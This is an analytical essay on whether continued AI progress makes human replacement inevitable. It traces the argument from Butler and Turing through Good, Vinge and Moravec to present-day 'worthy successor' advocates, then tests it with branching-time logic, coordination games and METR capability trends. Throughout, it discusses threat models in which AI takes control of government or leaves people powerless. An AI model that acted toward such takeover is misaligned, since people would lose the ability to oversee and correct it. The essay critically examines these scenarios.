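# Does inevitable AI progress make human replacement inevitable?

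## The argument and its history

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do what otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. Writers were predicting that such machines would take humanity's place long before anyone could build one, and the prediction now circulates inside the companies that build the most advanced systems. Some people offer it as a warning, others as good news. It usually comes down to three lines:

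1. AI will keep improving.
2. So AI will surpass people.
3. So AI will replace people.

Many people are nearly certain of the argument's first line, and they can easily become as certain of its last. Whether they should depends on what "AI progress" and "replacement" mean. AI progress is growth in what AI systems can do, not in how widely people use them or how much power they hold. Replacement means that AI takes over a role people now fill. People do paid work, steer their societies, and exist as a species, and these roles are so different that "AI will replace people" has no definite meaning until someone names the role.

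Equivocation is the use of one word or phrase in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion only seems to follow. For example, a driver might read the sign "Fine for parking here", which warns of a penalty, and conclude that parking there is fine. Few people would make this mistake because the two senses of "fine" are so different. The senses of "AI will win out" are much more alike. The phrase can mean that AI systems will get better test scores than people, that they will do most of the jobs, that they will hold political power, or that the human species will end. Evidence for one of these is not yet evidence for the next. Chess programs have been stronger than every human champion for decades, yet people still play chess, a few still earn a living at it, and the programs hold no political power.

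A defender of the argument can reply that these meanings describe steps that lead from one to the next. On this view, systems that outscore people get the jobs, because employers who use them undercut employers who don't. Whoever does the work ends up making the decisions, including whether humans continue to exist. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has a four-step version based on power. This argument does not equivocate, but each step is a separate claim about economics or politics that could fail for its own reasons, even if AI keeps improving.

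Versions of the argument differ on four questions. The first is how much of the human role is lost, which could be work, influence over society, or existence. The second is when the loss happens. The third is what takes over, which could be AI systems, human minds uploaded to computers, or heavily augmented humans. The fourth is who controls the change. AI systems might seize power against human wishes, people might deliberately hand it to them, or people might gradually lose it without anyone deciding. The classic texts give quite different answers, and most leave at least one question open.

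### From Butler to Moravec

On 13 June 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species* appeared, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. It was signed "Cellarius", but the writer was Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had followed the vegetable and animal kingdoms. He argued that people did for machines what natural selection did for animals, by keeping and improving the useful ones, and that this had led by many steps from the lever to the engines of a great steamship. Every day, he wrote, more people spent their lives tending machines. He thought the outcome was "simply a question of time", and that no philosophical mind could doubt that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

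Butler meant only that machines would become supreme. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. They would survive, even improve, and be better off than in their "present wild state", because the machines would need them for breeding, feeding and repairs. Butler thus specified both what would take over and how much people would lose, since they would give up their influence but keep their lives and a good deal of work. He gave no date beyond "in the course of ages". *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2025), which quotes that phrase from his letter, sums the letter up as a vision in which machines would inevitably replace humanity. This summary shows how easily the different senses of replacement are confused, since Butler expected people to be domesticated and fairly well off.

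Butler called the outcome beyond doubt, yet he also demanded a war to the death in which people would destroy every machine. If such a war could succeed, the outcome was not inevitable. He saw this difficulty and answered that anyone who thought the war impossible was admitting that the servitude had already begun. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant any of this, because the tone is mock-solemn throughout.

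The mathematician Alan Turing took up Butler's idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that thinking machines were possible. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, setting no date and referring to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had expanded his letter. Turing gave reasons why machines would become cleverer than people, but he inferred from this that they would take control without describing how they would get it or who would let them. He treated work as a separate question. He expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they would probably be wrong, because they would have plenty to do in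 trying to understand what the machines were saying.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the mechanism that later writers rely on. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. The usual term today is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

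In the paper's best-known sentence, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the sentence often drop the proviso, according to an essay on Gizmodo. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." With both included, Good does not seem to be predicting human replacement. He was confident about the intelligence explosion, but he made the happy outcome conditional on control. That condition is awkward, since people would be relying on the machine to explain how to restrain it. The only role he expected people to lose was that of inventor, and he thought survival might depend on building the machine. He put the chance that it would be built in the twentieth century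 at better than even, but it was not.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, turned Good's intelligence explosion into the version most people now know. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) used "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and our existing models of the future stop working. His most quoted claim is that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that competition would make this so, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that forbids the work only ensures that somebody else finishes first. He thought progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the danger and feared it.

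Vinge took seriously the idea that a Singularity might be impossible. He discussed Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine thought, and the possibility that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed. In that case, the hardware of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. On those assumptions, he wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". He argued that if a Singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it, but that people could still influence how it began. He compared it to an avalanche, which even at its largest is set off by small things. People start this one, and they "have the freedom to establish initial conditions", even if it is not clear which nudge would be the right one.

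Vinge's answers to the four questions are mixed. He was definite about timing and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept those dates but described the event as the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome", which leaves room for a catastrophe that would prevent it. He was open-minded about what would take over. Besides computers that "wake up", he listed networks that do so together with their users, close links between computers and people, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought confinement and built-in rules would fail as means of control. The outcomes he considered possible for people ranged from physical extinction to a golden age in which humans become their own successors and those who prefer to stay as they are are treated kindly. The paper's abstract describes that whole range as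 the end of "the human era". Vinge called the arrival of greater intelligence unavoidable, but left almost entirely open what would happen to people afterwards.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, went further than any of them. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He argued that people inherit both genes and culture, and that a growing share of the culture is stored outside their bodies, in libraries and computers. Machines do more of the work of maintaining it each year. Once they can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, the culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". This argument is much fuller than Turing's "therefore", but it has a gap near the end, because a culture that can continue without people may still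 include them.

Moravec's later wording suggests that he saw a difference between humans losing their roles and humans going extinct. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that robots "will displace humans from essential roles" but only that they "could displace us from existence". The prospect of extinction did not alarm him much, since he regarded the machines as humanity's children. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalled predicting in *Mind Children* that a ten-thousand-dollar personal computer would achieve humanlike performance in forty years, or by about 2028.

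Moravec is least consistent about how much control people have. *Mind Children* describes people being swept away by a "tide of cultural change", which sounds like something no one decides. *The Universal Robot*, a 1991 essay, describes a similar drift, in which robot servants make more and more decisions on their own and slowly develop purposes while becoming indispensable. Yet *Mind Children* also says that humans have acquired partial sight, can choose their goals, and can guide evolution if they want to. Moravec was urging them to guide it towards the machines, which would make little sense if the outcome were the same whatever they did.

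### Who makes the argument now

Today's most open defenders of replacement tend to present it as a goal. Sigal Samuel described them in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), after attending an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wanted his guests to think about a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to take over from us. He argues that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, that humanity is the torch that now carries it, and that a better torch may be possible. The guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape US AI policy.

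Even those guests disagreed about whether and how AI should replace humans. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, but expected only some of them to make it through. A researcher at a major AI company was content for humans not to survive, reasoning that AI systems learn from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, wanted AI to remain a tool. The attendance list shows that some influential people are willing to listen to the case for replacement, but it doesn't show how common that view is in the industry, because Faggella chose the guests. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly took the opposite position in May 2026, saying that the company wanted tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

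"It will happen" and "it would be good" are separate claims, and neither supports the other. Faggella could be right that a worthy successor would be a good thing even if nobody ever builds one. Conversely, an employee of a big AI lab told the writer Ruxandra Teslo that permanent rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived, and that nobody could now stop it from arriving (Teslo, 2026, *Handing over humanity*). His remark contains the whole three-line pattern. Teslo published it in the same month that AI leaders argued in public over whether people should ever hand such power to machines.

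Examples of this shift between senses are still easy to find. David Shapiro used to accept the successor argument and no longer does, but tries to treat it fairly in *"AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor."* (2026). Shapiro finds one point hardest to dispute, that no scientific or engineering principle keeps humans superior to machines forever. That point supports the claim that AI will surpass people. The essay's title, a slogan Shapiro rejects, makes a different claim, that AI is our successor.

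Elon Musk gave a shorter example in October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system). Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace the human species, but the post also fits disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to steer society, whether or not they survive and live well. Torres (2026) discusses the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* under the heading "Replacement or Disempowerment?"

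### Forecasts as readings of history

Butler, Vinge and Moravec had very few intelligent machines to study, so they relied on a view of the past. Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, think most forecasters still do. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. Strong transformationalists think this change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. The paper's main subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people across a range of tasks. Fisher and Severini say Vinge set the pattern for the strong view by combining steadily accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion and the human desire to get ahead of rivals.

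The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagree about whether technological progress will keep accelerating. Kurzweil argues that single technologies level off but that each is followed by one that improves faster, so progress as a whole grows exponentially and reaches a singularity in the mid-2040s. Modis, whose research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's book, reads the record as the middle of an S-curve, which rises fast and then flattens towards a limit. The data cannot easily settle this because an S-curve begins almost exactly like an exponential. An S-curve with limit L, growth rate k and midpoint m has the height L / (1 + e^(−k(t−m))) at time t, which is very close to L·e^(k(t−m)) long before the midpoint. An observer at that stage cannot tell from the curve's shape whether there is a ceiling or where it lies.

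Extrapolating accelerating growth and extrapolating a plateau have both produced wrong forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal output to predict that technological progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put the US figure at about 92 per cent and rising.

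Fisher and Severini aim these points at the claim that AI will transform society. Replacement is a stronger claim, and it also relies on reading history as a process in which more capable kinds of thing push out less capable ones. Moravec describes genes losing an "evolutionary race", and Vinge models the Singularity on the rise of humankind among the animals. The same history also supports gentler readings. In Butler's series of kingdoms, animals came after plants, but plants still exist. So even the steepest of Kurzweil's curves gives no reason, by itself, to expect the end of humanity or even of human government.

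Fisher and Severini also argue that people who believe AGI is coming whatever anyone does have a strong motive to get there first. If enough powerful competitors believe it, their race may make it true. Fisher and Severini argue from incentives and don't measure how far such beliefs have moved money or policy, but their argument agrees with Vinge's own reasoning about competition. If they are right, a single company would change little by dropping out, but all the competitors together could still slow down, so AGI would not be inevitable for the group as a whole. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes the more political complaint that the technologists who call superintelligence inevitable also cast themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

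## What "inevitable" can mean

People who call superintelligence inevitable may mean any of several things. The strongest claim is that the laws of physics leave no alternative. Fernando Borretti, in *On Inevitability* (2026), would reserve the word for cases like this, such as the orbits of the planets, the sunrise and the conservation laws. Physics may well permit superintelligence, and Borretti finds it reasonable to think that people could build machines that do the brain's work better, faster and more cheaply. But no known law of physics makes anyone build them. A determinist might answer that physics fixes human actions too. In that case everything that happens is inevitable, including whatever people do to prevent their replacement, so calling superintelligence inevitable doesn't distinguish it from anything else.

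A weaker claim is that something will happen eventually. Butler made this claim when he called machine supremacy "simply a question of time". Borretti objects that the claim covers the whole future, and that almost anything will happen over so long a period. Human extinction is inevitable in this sense, if only because of thermodynamics. That would be true even if nobody ever built another computer, so it is not evidence about AI. Borretti complains that people nevertheless treat the distant future as a reason to build superintelligence now.

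Borretti makes the claim more precise by calling an event "n-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within n years. Someone might hold, for example, that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. This dated inevitability is riskier to assert than inevitability with no date, because anything 5-inevitable is also 10-inevitable, and inevitable at some time, but the reverse does not hold. If September 2031 came without AGI, anyone who had called it 5-inevitable in August 2026 would have been wrong. Its arrival in 2030 would not prove them right, because it might still have been avoidable.

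Other things become unavoidable only after something else has happened. A person who has jumped out of an aeroplane will reach the ground, but did not have to jump. Readers can easily mistake this conditional inevitability for the unconditional kind when a writer puts the condition in a subordinate clause. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an example from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote that if AI's exponential progress continues, "which is not certain", it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything.

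Something can also be unavoidable for each person acting alone but avoidable for everyone together. No single driver can prevent the morning traffic jam by staying at home, but there would be no jam if all of them did. The AI lab employee who told Teslo that nobody could now stop superintelligence was well placed to know that he couldn't stop it himself, but it is much harder for one employee to judge whether anyone could.

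Finally, "inevitable" may mean very probable. Scaling laws predict how AI's general abilities grow as developers use more computing power. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that if these laws hold for another year or two, "we are likely to get" what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. His prediction is conditional, and "likely" is much weaker than "cannot possibly".

### A tree of futures

Logicians can distinguish most of these claims precisely by picturing time as a tree that branches towards the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) traces the idea to a letter that Saul Kripke sent to the logician Arthur Prior in 1958. Each point on the tree, called a moment, represents the state of the whole world at an instant. Each branch, called a history, represents one complete course of events. Branches share a past until they split, and they never rejoin.

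Computer scientists use such trees to check that programs behave properly, since a program can also run in many different ways. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave a fast method for doing so, with formulas that include these:

- **AF p**: on every branch, p happens sooner or later. They read this as "p is inevitable".
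- **EF p**: on at least one branch, p happens sooner or later. They read this as "p potentially holds".
- **AG p**: p holds at every point on every branch.

Borretti's number fits in as a subscript, so that AF≤5 p means that p happens within five years on every branch.

To apply the formulas to AI, let *progress* stand for the arrival of superintelligence. Let *replacement* stand for AI taking over one particular role, the government of society. Here is a small tree of futures:

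```
                             ┌── AI takes over government      (branch 1)
today ── superintelligence ──┤
                             └── people govern from then on    (branch 2)
```

AF progress is true in this tree because superintelligence arrives on both branches. EF replacement is true because of branch 1, but AF replacement is false because of branch 2. So AF progress does not imply AF replacement, and the argument from inevitable superintelligence to inevitable AI government needs another premise. The tree shows this without being a forecast, because one coherent case with a true premise and a false conclusion is enough.

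A defender of the argument will say that branch 2 could never really happen. Perhaps it couldn't, but that is a further claim. Written as a formula, it is

AG(progress → AF replacement)

In words, at every point on every branch, if superintelligence has arrived, then every continuation from there leads to AI government. With this premise the argument works. AF progress guarantees that superintelligence arrives at some point on every branch. The added premise guarantees that every continuation from that point reaches replacement, and the rest of the branch is one of those continuations.

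Conditional inevitability always has this form. Clarke and colleagues give the example of two programs that can't perform a certain task at the same time. They prove that once the first program requests a turn, it will eventually get one. The formula would hold even if the program never requested a turn. Similarly, AG(progress → AF replacement) could be true in a world that never builds superintelligence.

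Clarke and colleagues could prove their formula because their method checks every state the two programs can reach. In their tests, it handled several hundred states in seconds. Nobody can list the states of human history, so a defender of the missing premise needs a general reason why replacement follows from all of them. One candidate is that competition always defeats societies that keep people in charge. A single exception would refute such a reason, so it has to cover the branches where people spent decades preparing for superintelligence as well as those where they did nothing.

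The weaker claim AG(progress → EF replacement), that AI government is always possible once superintelligence exists, is much easier to support. A detailed story of how AI might seize power is evidence for it, since the story describes one branch. But together with AF progress, this claim implies only EF replacement, meaning that replacement is possible. That is a reason to worry, but it does not show that replacement is inevitable.

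People can accept either premise without the other. Borretti denies that superintelligence is inevitable, at least in the next ten years, but he more or less accepts the missing premise. He thinks that people who are economically useless will be powerless, that "in the fullness of time" there will be no people, and that no laws or institutions could change this. He therefore wants to prevent superintelligence rather than prepare for it. Good's proviso about control put him closer to the opposite view.

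What is inevitable also changes with time. Prior thought philosophers should more often ask "When was it possible?" when they hear that something was possible, because events rule out possibilities over time. The same question applies to inevitability. If Borretti is right, AF replacement is false today and would become true on the day superintelligence arrived. Someone who says replacement is already inevitable is claiming that the last chance to avoid it has passed, and should be able to say roughly when.

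The word "or" causes a different problem. Suppose that p happens on one branch and q on the other:

```
         ┌── p
today ───┤
         └── q
```

AF(p or q) is true because every branch reaches p or q. AF p is false because the lower branch never reaches p, and AF q is false because the upper branch never reaches q. So it can be inevitable that one of two things happens even when neither is inevitable on its own.

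Amodei makes a claim like this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay that Axios quotes. He describes humanity as entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable", but says it is deeply unclear whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to handle the power it brings. If p is passing this test and q is failing it, he asserts AF(p or q) and leaves both AF p and AF q open. Quoting him as saying that disaster is inevitable, or that success is, goes beyond what he wrote.

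Borretti makes a similar point about people who see superintelligence as humanity's destiny. He argues that the trends they cite would equally support futures in which people enhance themselves or upload their minds, and that these futures exclude one another. Even if the trends proved that something would succeed present-day humans, they would not show what it would be.

### Who could stop it

A tree of this kind doesn't represent the people whose choices decide which branch the world takes. *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (2020) traces the first logics of what agents are able to do to philosophical questions. Two influential approaches then appeared independently in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Pauly's coalition logic describes what a group can guarantee in a single step, while the logic in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur,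 Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) describes what it can guarantee over the long run. In the second logic, each step of the tree results from the choices of several players. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩p means that the members of group C have strategies that make p true whatever everyone else does.

Imagine three AI developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, who are the only ones able to build superintelligence. Every year each of them decides whether to continue or stop, and superintelligence arrives if even one continues. Three developers with two options each can make eight combinations of choices, and seven of these lead to superintelligence. Let s stand for its arrival and ¬s for its absence:

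- ⟨⟨Alder⟩⟩G¬s is false. Alder cannot guarantee that superintelligence never arrives, because Birch or Cedar may continue. The same goes for Birch and for Cedar.
- ⟨⟨Alder, Birch⟩⟩G¬s is false too, because Cedar may continue. No other pair does any better.
- ⟨⟨Alder, Birch, Cedar⟩⟩G¬s is true. If all three stop every year, superintelligence never arrives.

The head of each company can truthfully say "I cannot stop it", but "It cannot be stopped" and AF s are both false, because there is a branch on which all three stop. AF s would be true only if all the players acting together could not avoid superintelligence. Alur and colleagues make the same point about properties that have to hold throughout a system's run. For such a property to hold, they write, it is "necessary (but not sufficient)" that no single part can violate it.

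"I cannot stop it" also does not mean that somebody else can make it happen. Alur and colleagues describe a game that works like two people each showing heads or tails at the same moment. The first person cannot make the coins match, even though the second cannot stop them from matching. Neither person controls the result, and a match is not inevitable.

Showing that the three developers could stop doesn't show that they would. To decide whether ⟨⟨C⟩⟩p is true, Alur and colleagues imagine a single player making all the group's moves. Real companies have to reach an agreement, and whether they do depends on what each stands to gain. Suppose the scores below measure how good each result is for one developer. They differ only in what the developer gains by continuing alone.

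| What the other two do | This developer stops | It continues, if winning pays | It continues, if winning is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| At least one continues | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If winning is beneficial, each developer does better by continuing, no matter what the others do. All three therefore continue and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if all had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If winning is dangerous, a developer does best by stopping if both of the others stop, and by continuing if either of them continues. "All stop" and "all continue" are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the others to do and can verify about them. The formula for the three together is true in both cases because it does not include anyone's preferences.

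Much of the argument about racing China depends on whether building superintelligence first would benefit the winner. People who say "if we don't build it, China will" usually assume it would. Borretti answers that if Americans can see that superintelligence would be catastrophic, the Chinese can too, and that neither side wants to destroy itself. He may be right about their interests, but his argument works only if both governments share his view of the danger. Even then, each would want a way to check that the other had stopped.

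Borretti's better argument is that very few actors are involved. By his count there are in effect only two frontier AI companies, both in the same city. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move the frontier slightly, hire from the same small pool of people, and have little political power to resist regulation. Only the United States and China are in the race. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted and even North Korea managed to build. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. A group this small would find it much easier to reach an agreement than dozens of countries would. But if only the leaders stopped, slower developers could still reach the same capabilities later, so a lasting halt would have to include everyone who might eventually succeed.

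Borretti cites nuclear power, which he calls "effectively illegal everywhere", as evidence that societies sometimes give up valuable technology. The phrase is an exaggeration, because China is still building reactors, and his argument depends most on restraint by China. The example does show that large economic benefits don't guarantee that a technology will be used.

Another of Alur and colleagues' examples shows how a group can lose an ability it once had. A train needs a controller's permission to enter a railway crossing. The controller can keep the train out until permission is granted, but after that the train can choose whether to enter. People may likewise be able to prevent AI government before superintelligence exists but not afterwards. The players would then include the AI systems. There might still be a branch on which people went on governing, so that AF replacement was false,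 but only because the AI systems chose to let them. For someone who cares about human control, the relevant formula is ⟨⟨people⟩⟩G¬replacement, which means that people can prevent AI government whatever the AI systems do.

The crossing example also applies to the common claim that somebody is bound to build superintelligence sooner or later. The train cannot guarantee on its own that it will ever get through, because the controller might refuse every request. Alur and colleagues show that it can if they add a fairness rule, which requires a controller who keeps receiving requests to grant one eventually. The "sooner or later" argument depends on a similar assumption that people cannot keep refusing forever, though this sets no deadline. The assumption is plausible for a world with many independent developers and weak enforcement, but less so for one with few developers and strong enforcement.

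### When "inevitable" means "very likely"

A defender of the argument may object that this is too strict, since in ordinary speech people call an election result inevitable when they only mean that it is very likely. The objection is fair, and the argument can hardly work without this looser meaning, because on the strict reading even AF progress is false if an asteroid or a nuclear war ends computing first on even one branch.

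However, accepting the reply means giving up the distinction, also found in ordinary speech, between what will happen and what will inevitably happen. Prior developed a logic in which nothing is truly going to happen until it is "beyond stopping". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most logicians now consider this logic inadequate, partly because it erases that distinction. A forecaster who says AI will inevitably take over government could be right that it will happen but wrong that it was inevitable.

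Replacing "inevitable" with "very likely" does not close the gap in the argument either. Suppose each branch of the first tree has a probability. Superintelligence has a probability of 100 per cent because it arrives on both branches, but AI government occurs only on branch 1, which could have a probability of 1 per cent or 99 per cent. The defender therefore still needs the missing premise, which is now that replacement is very likely once superintelligence exists. Evidence that AI keeps improving does not establish this premise. If something else does, and both premises are very likely but not certain, the minimum probability they guarantee for the conclusion is still lower than the probability of either premise.

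The concession matters most when people use inevitability as a reason not to act. If AF replacement were true, no one could prevent replacement. But replacement could be highly probable and still preventable, since the probability may be high only because of what people are expected to do. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of superintelligence at 95 per cent because Alder, Birch and Cedar all seem determined to continue. The three companies cannot then cite that figure as proof that they cannot stop together, since it is based on a guess that they won't.

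Borretti argues that treating something as 100 per cent certain distorts people's thinking in this way. His example is the mass unemployment that would follow if AI outcompeted people at every job. Governments could tax the AI economy and pay everyone an income, as is usually proposed, but a state that no longer needed its citizens' work might in time see little reason to keep paying them. People who think superintelligence is inevitable respond by looking for laws and institutions that would restrain such a state. Borretti thinks they will find none, and that their certainty stops them from considering how to prevent superintelligence. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at 95 per cent can be more hopeful than he is about institutions, but still has to weigh building them against trying to prevent superintelligence.

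## How certain continued AI progress is

The argument for replacement begins with the claim that AI will keep improving, and the recent evidence for this is strong. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions this work alongside AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. But famous theorems are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. Most people judge that using a chart from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models.

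### The time-horizon trend

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries every task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length t, which has roughly this form:

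P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

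*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), so three more years would take it to about 27,000 hours, or more than thirteen years of full-time work.

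The exact rate depends on which tasks METR includes and which years it counts. The original trend, for 2019 to 2025, had a doubling time of seven months. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

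Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated both in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* while allowing for such errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were twice the true value, every horizon would be too, but the time between doublings would stay the same. The trend could still be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more able people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

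A steady doubling time also does not mean that AI improves by equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed this easier range by early 2025, so the finding casts more doubt on the earlier trend than on the recent one.

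Even people who know the data well find it hard to forecast a single year. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original guess, but it had changed the tasks by then, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

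### What the trend leaves out

The time horizon measures peak ability at certain kinds of computer work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job. It compares the models with a new employee or outside contractor who lacks background knowledge, and points out that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply the much stronger claim that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

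Progress may be slower where answers are hard to check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, and it warned that the acceleration might not extend to other areas.

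METR's November update therefore included tasks that need more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Judgment seems to be improving too, but nobody has a reliable doubling time for it.

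The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks the gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work is very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. By one extrapolation, the best AI in September 2026 could do tasks 26.7 hours long 80 per cent of the time. Naam calculates that this length was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which would have been about 12 minutes.

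That comparison has weaknesses. The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on another index, not from a METR test, and some of the tasks OpenAI's staff set may have been impossible. But even if Naam's ratio were ten times too high, the extrapolation would still be thirteen times OpenAI's figure. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. If that continued, it would undermine the forecasts more than a low starting point would, but four months is a short period.

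Kelly and colleagues designed a test to measure reliability rather than peak ability. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and arranged them in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

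Part of this fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time and a hundred in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. This made the questions unusually hard for AI, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. Still, they show that models capable of very advanced work can make elementary mistakes, which matters most in long tasks where one uncorrected mistake spoils the result.

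METR's chart gives some evidence about reliability, since the horizon at 80 per cent success has grown at a similar rate to the horizon at 50 per cent. METR expects similar growth at higher success rates, but has not measured a 99 per cent horizon because that would take many more tasks.

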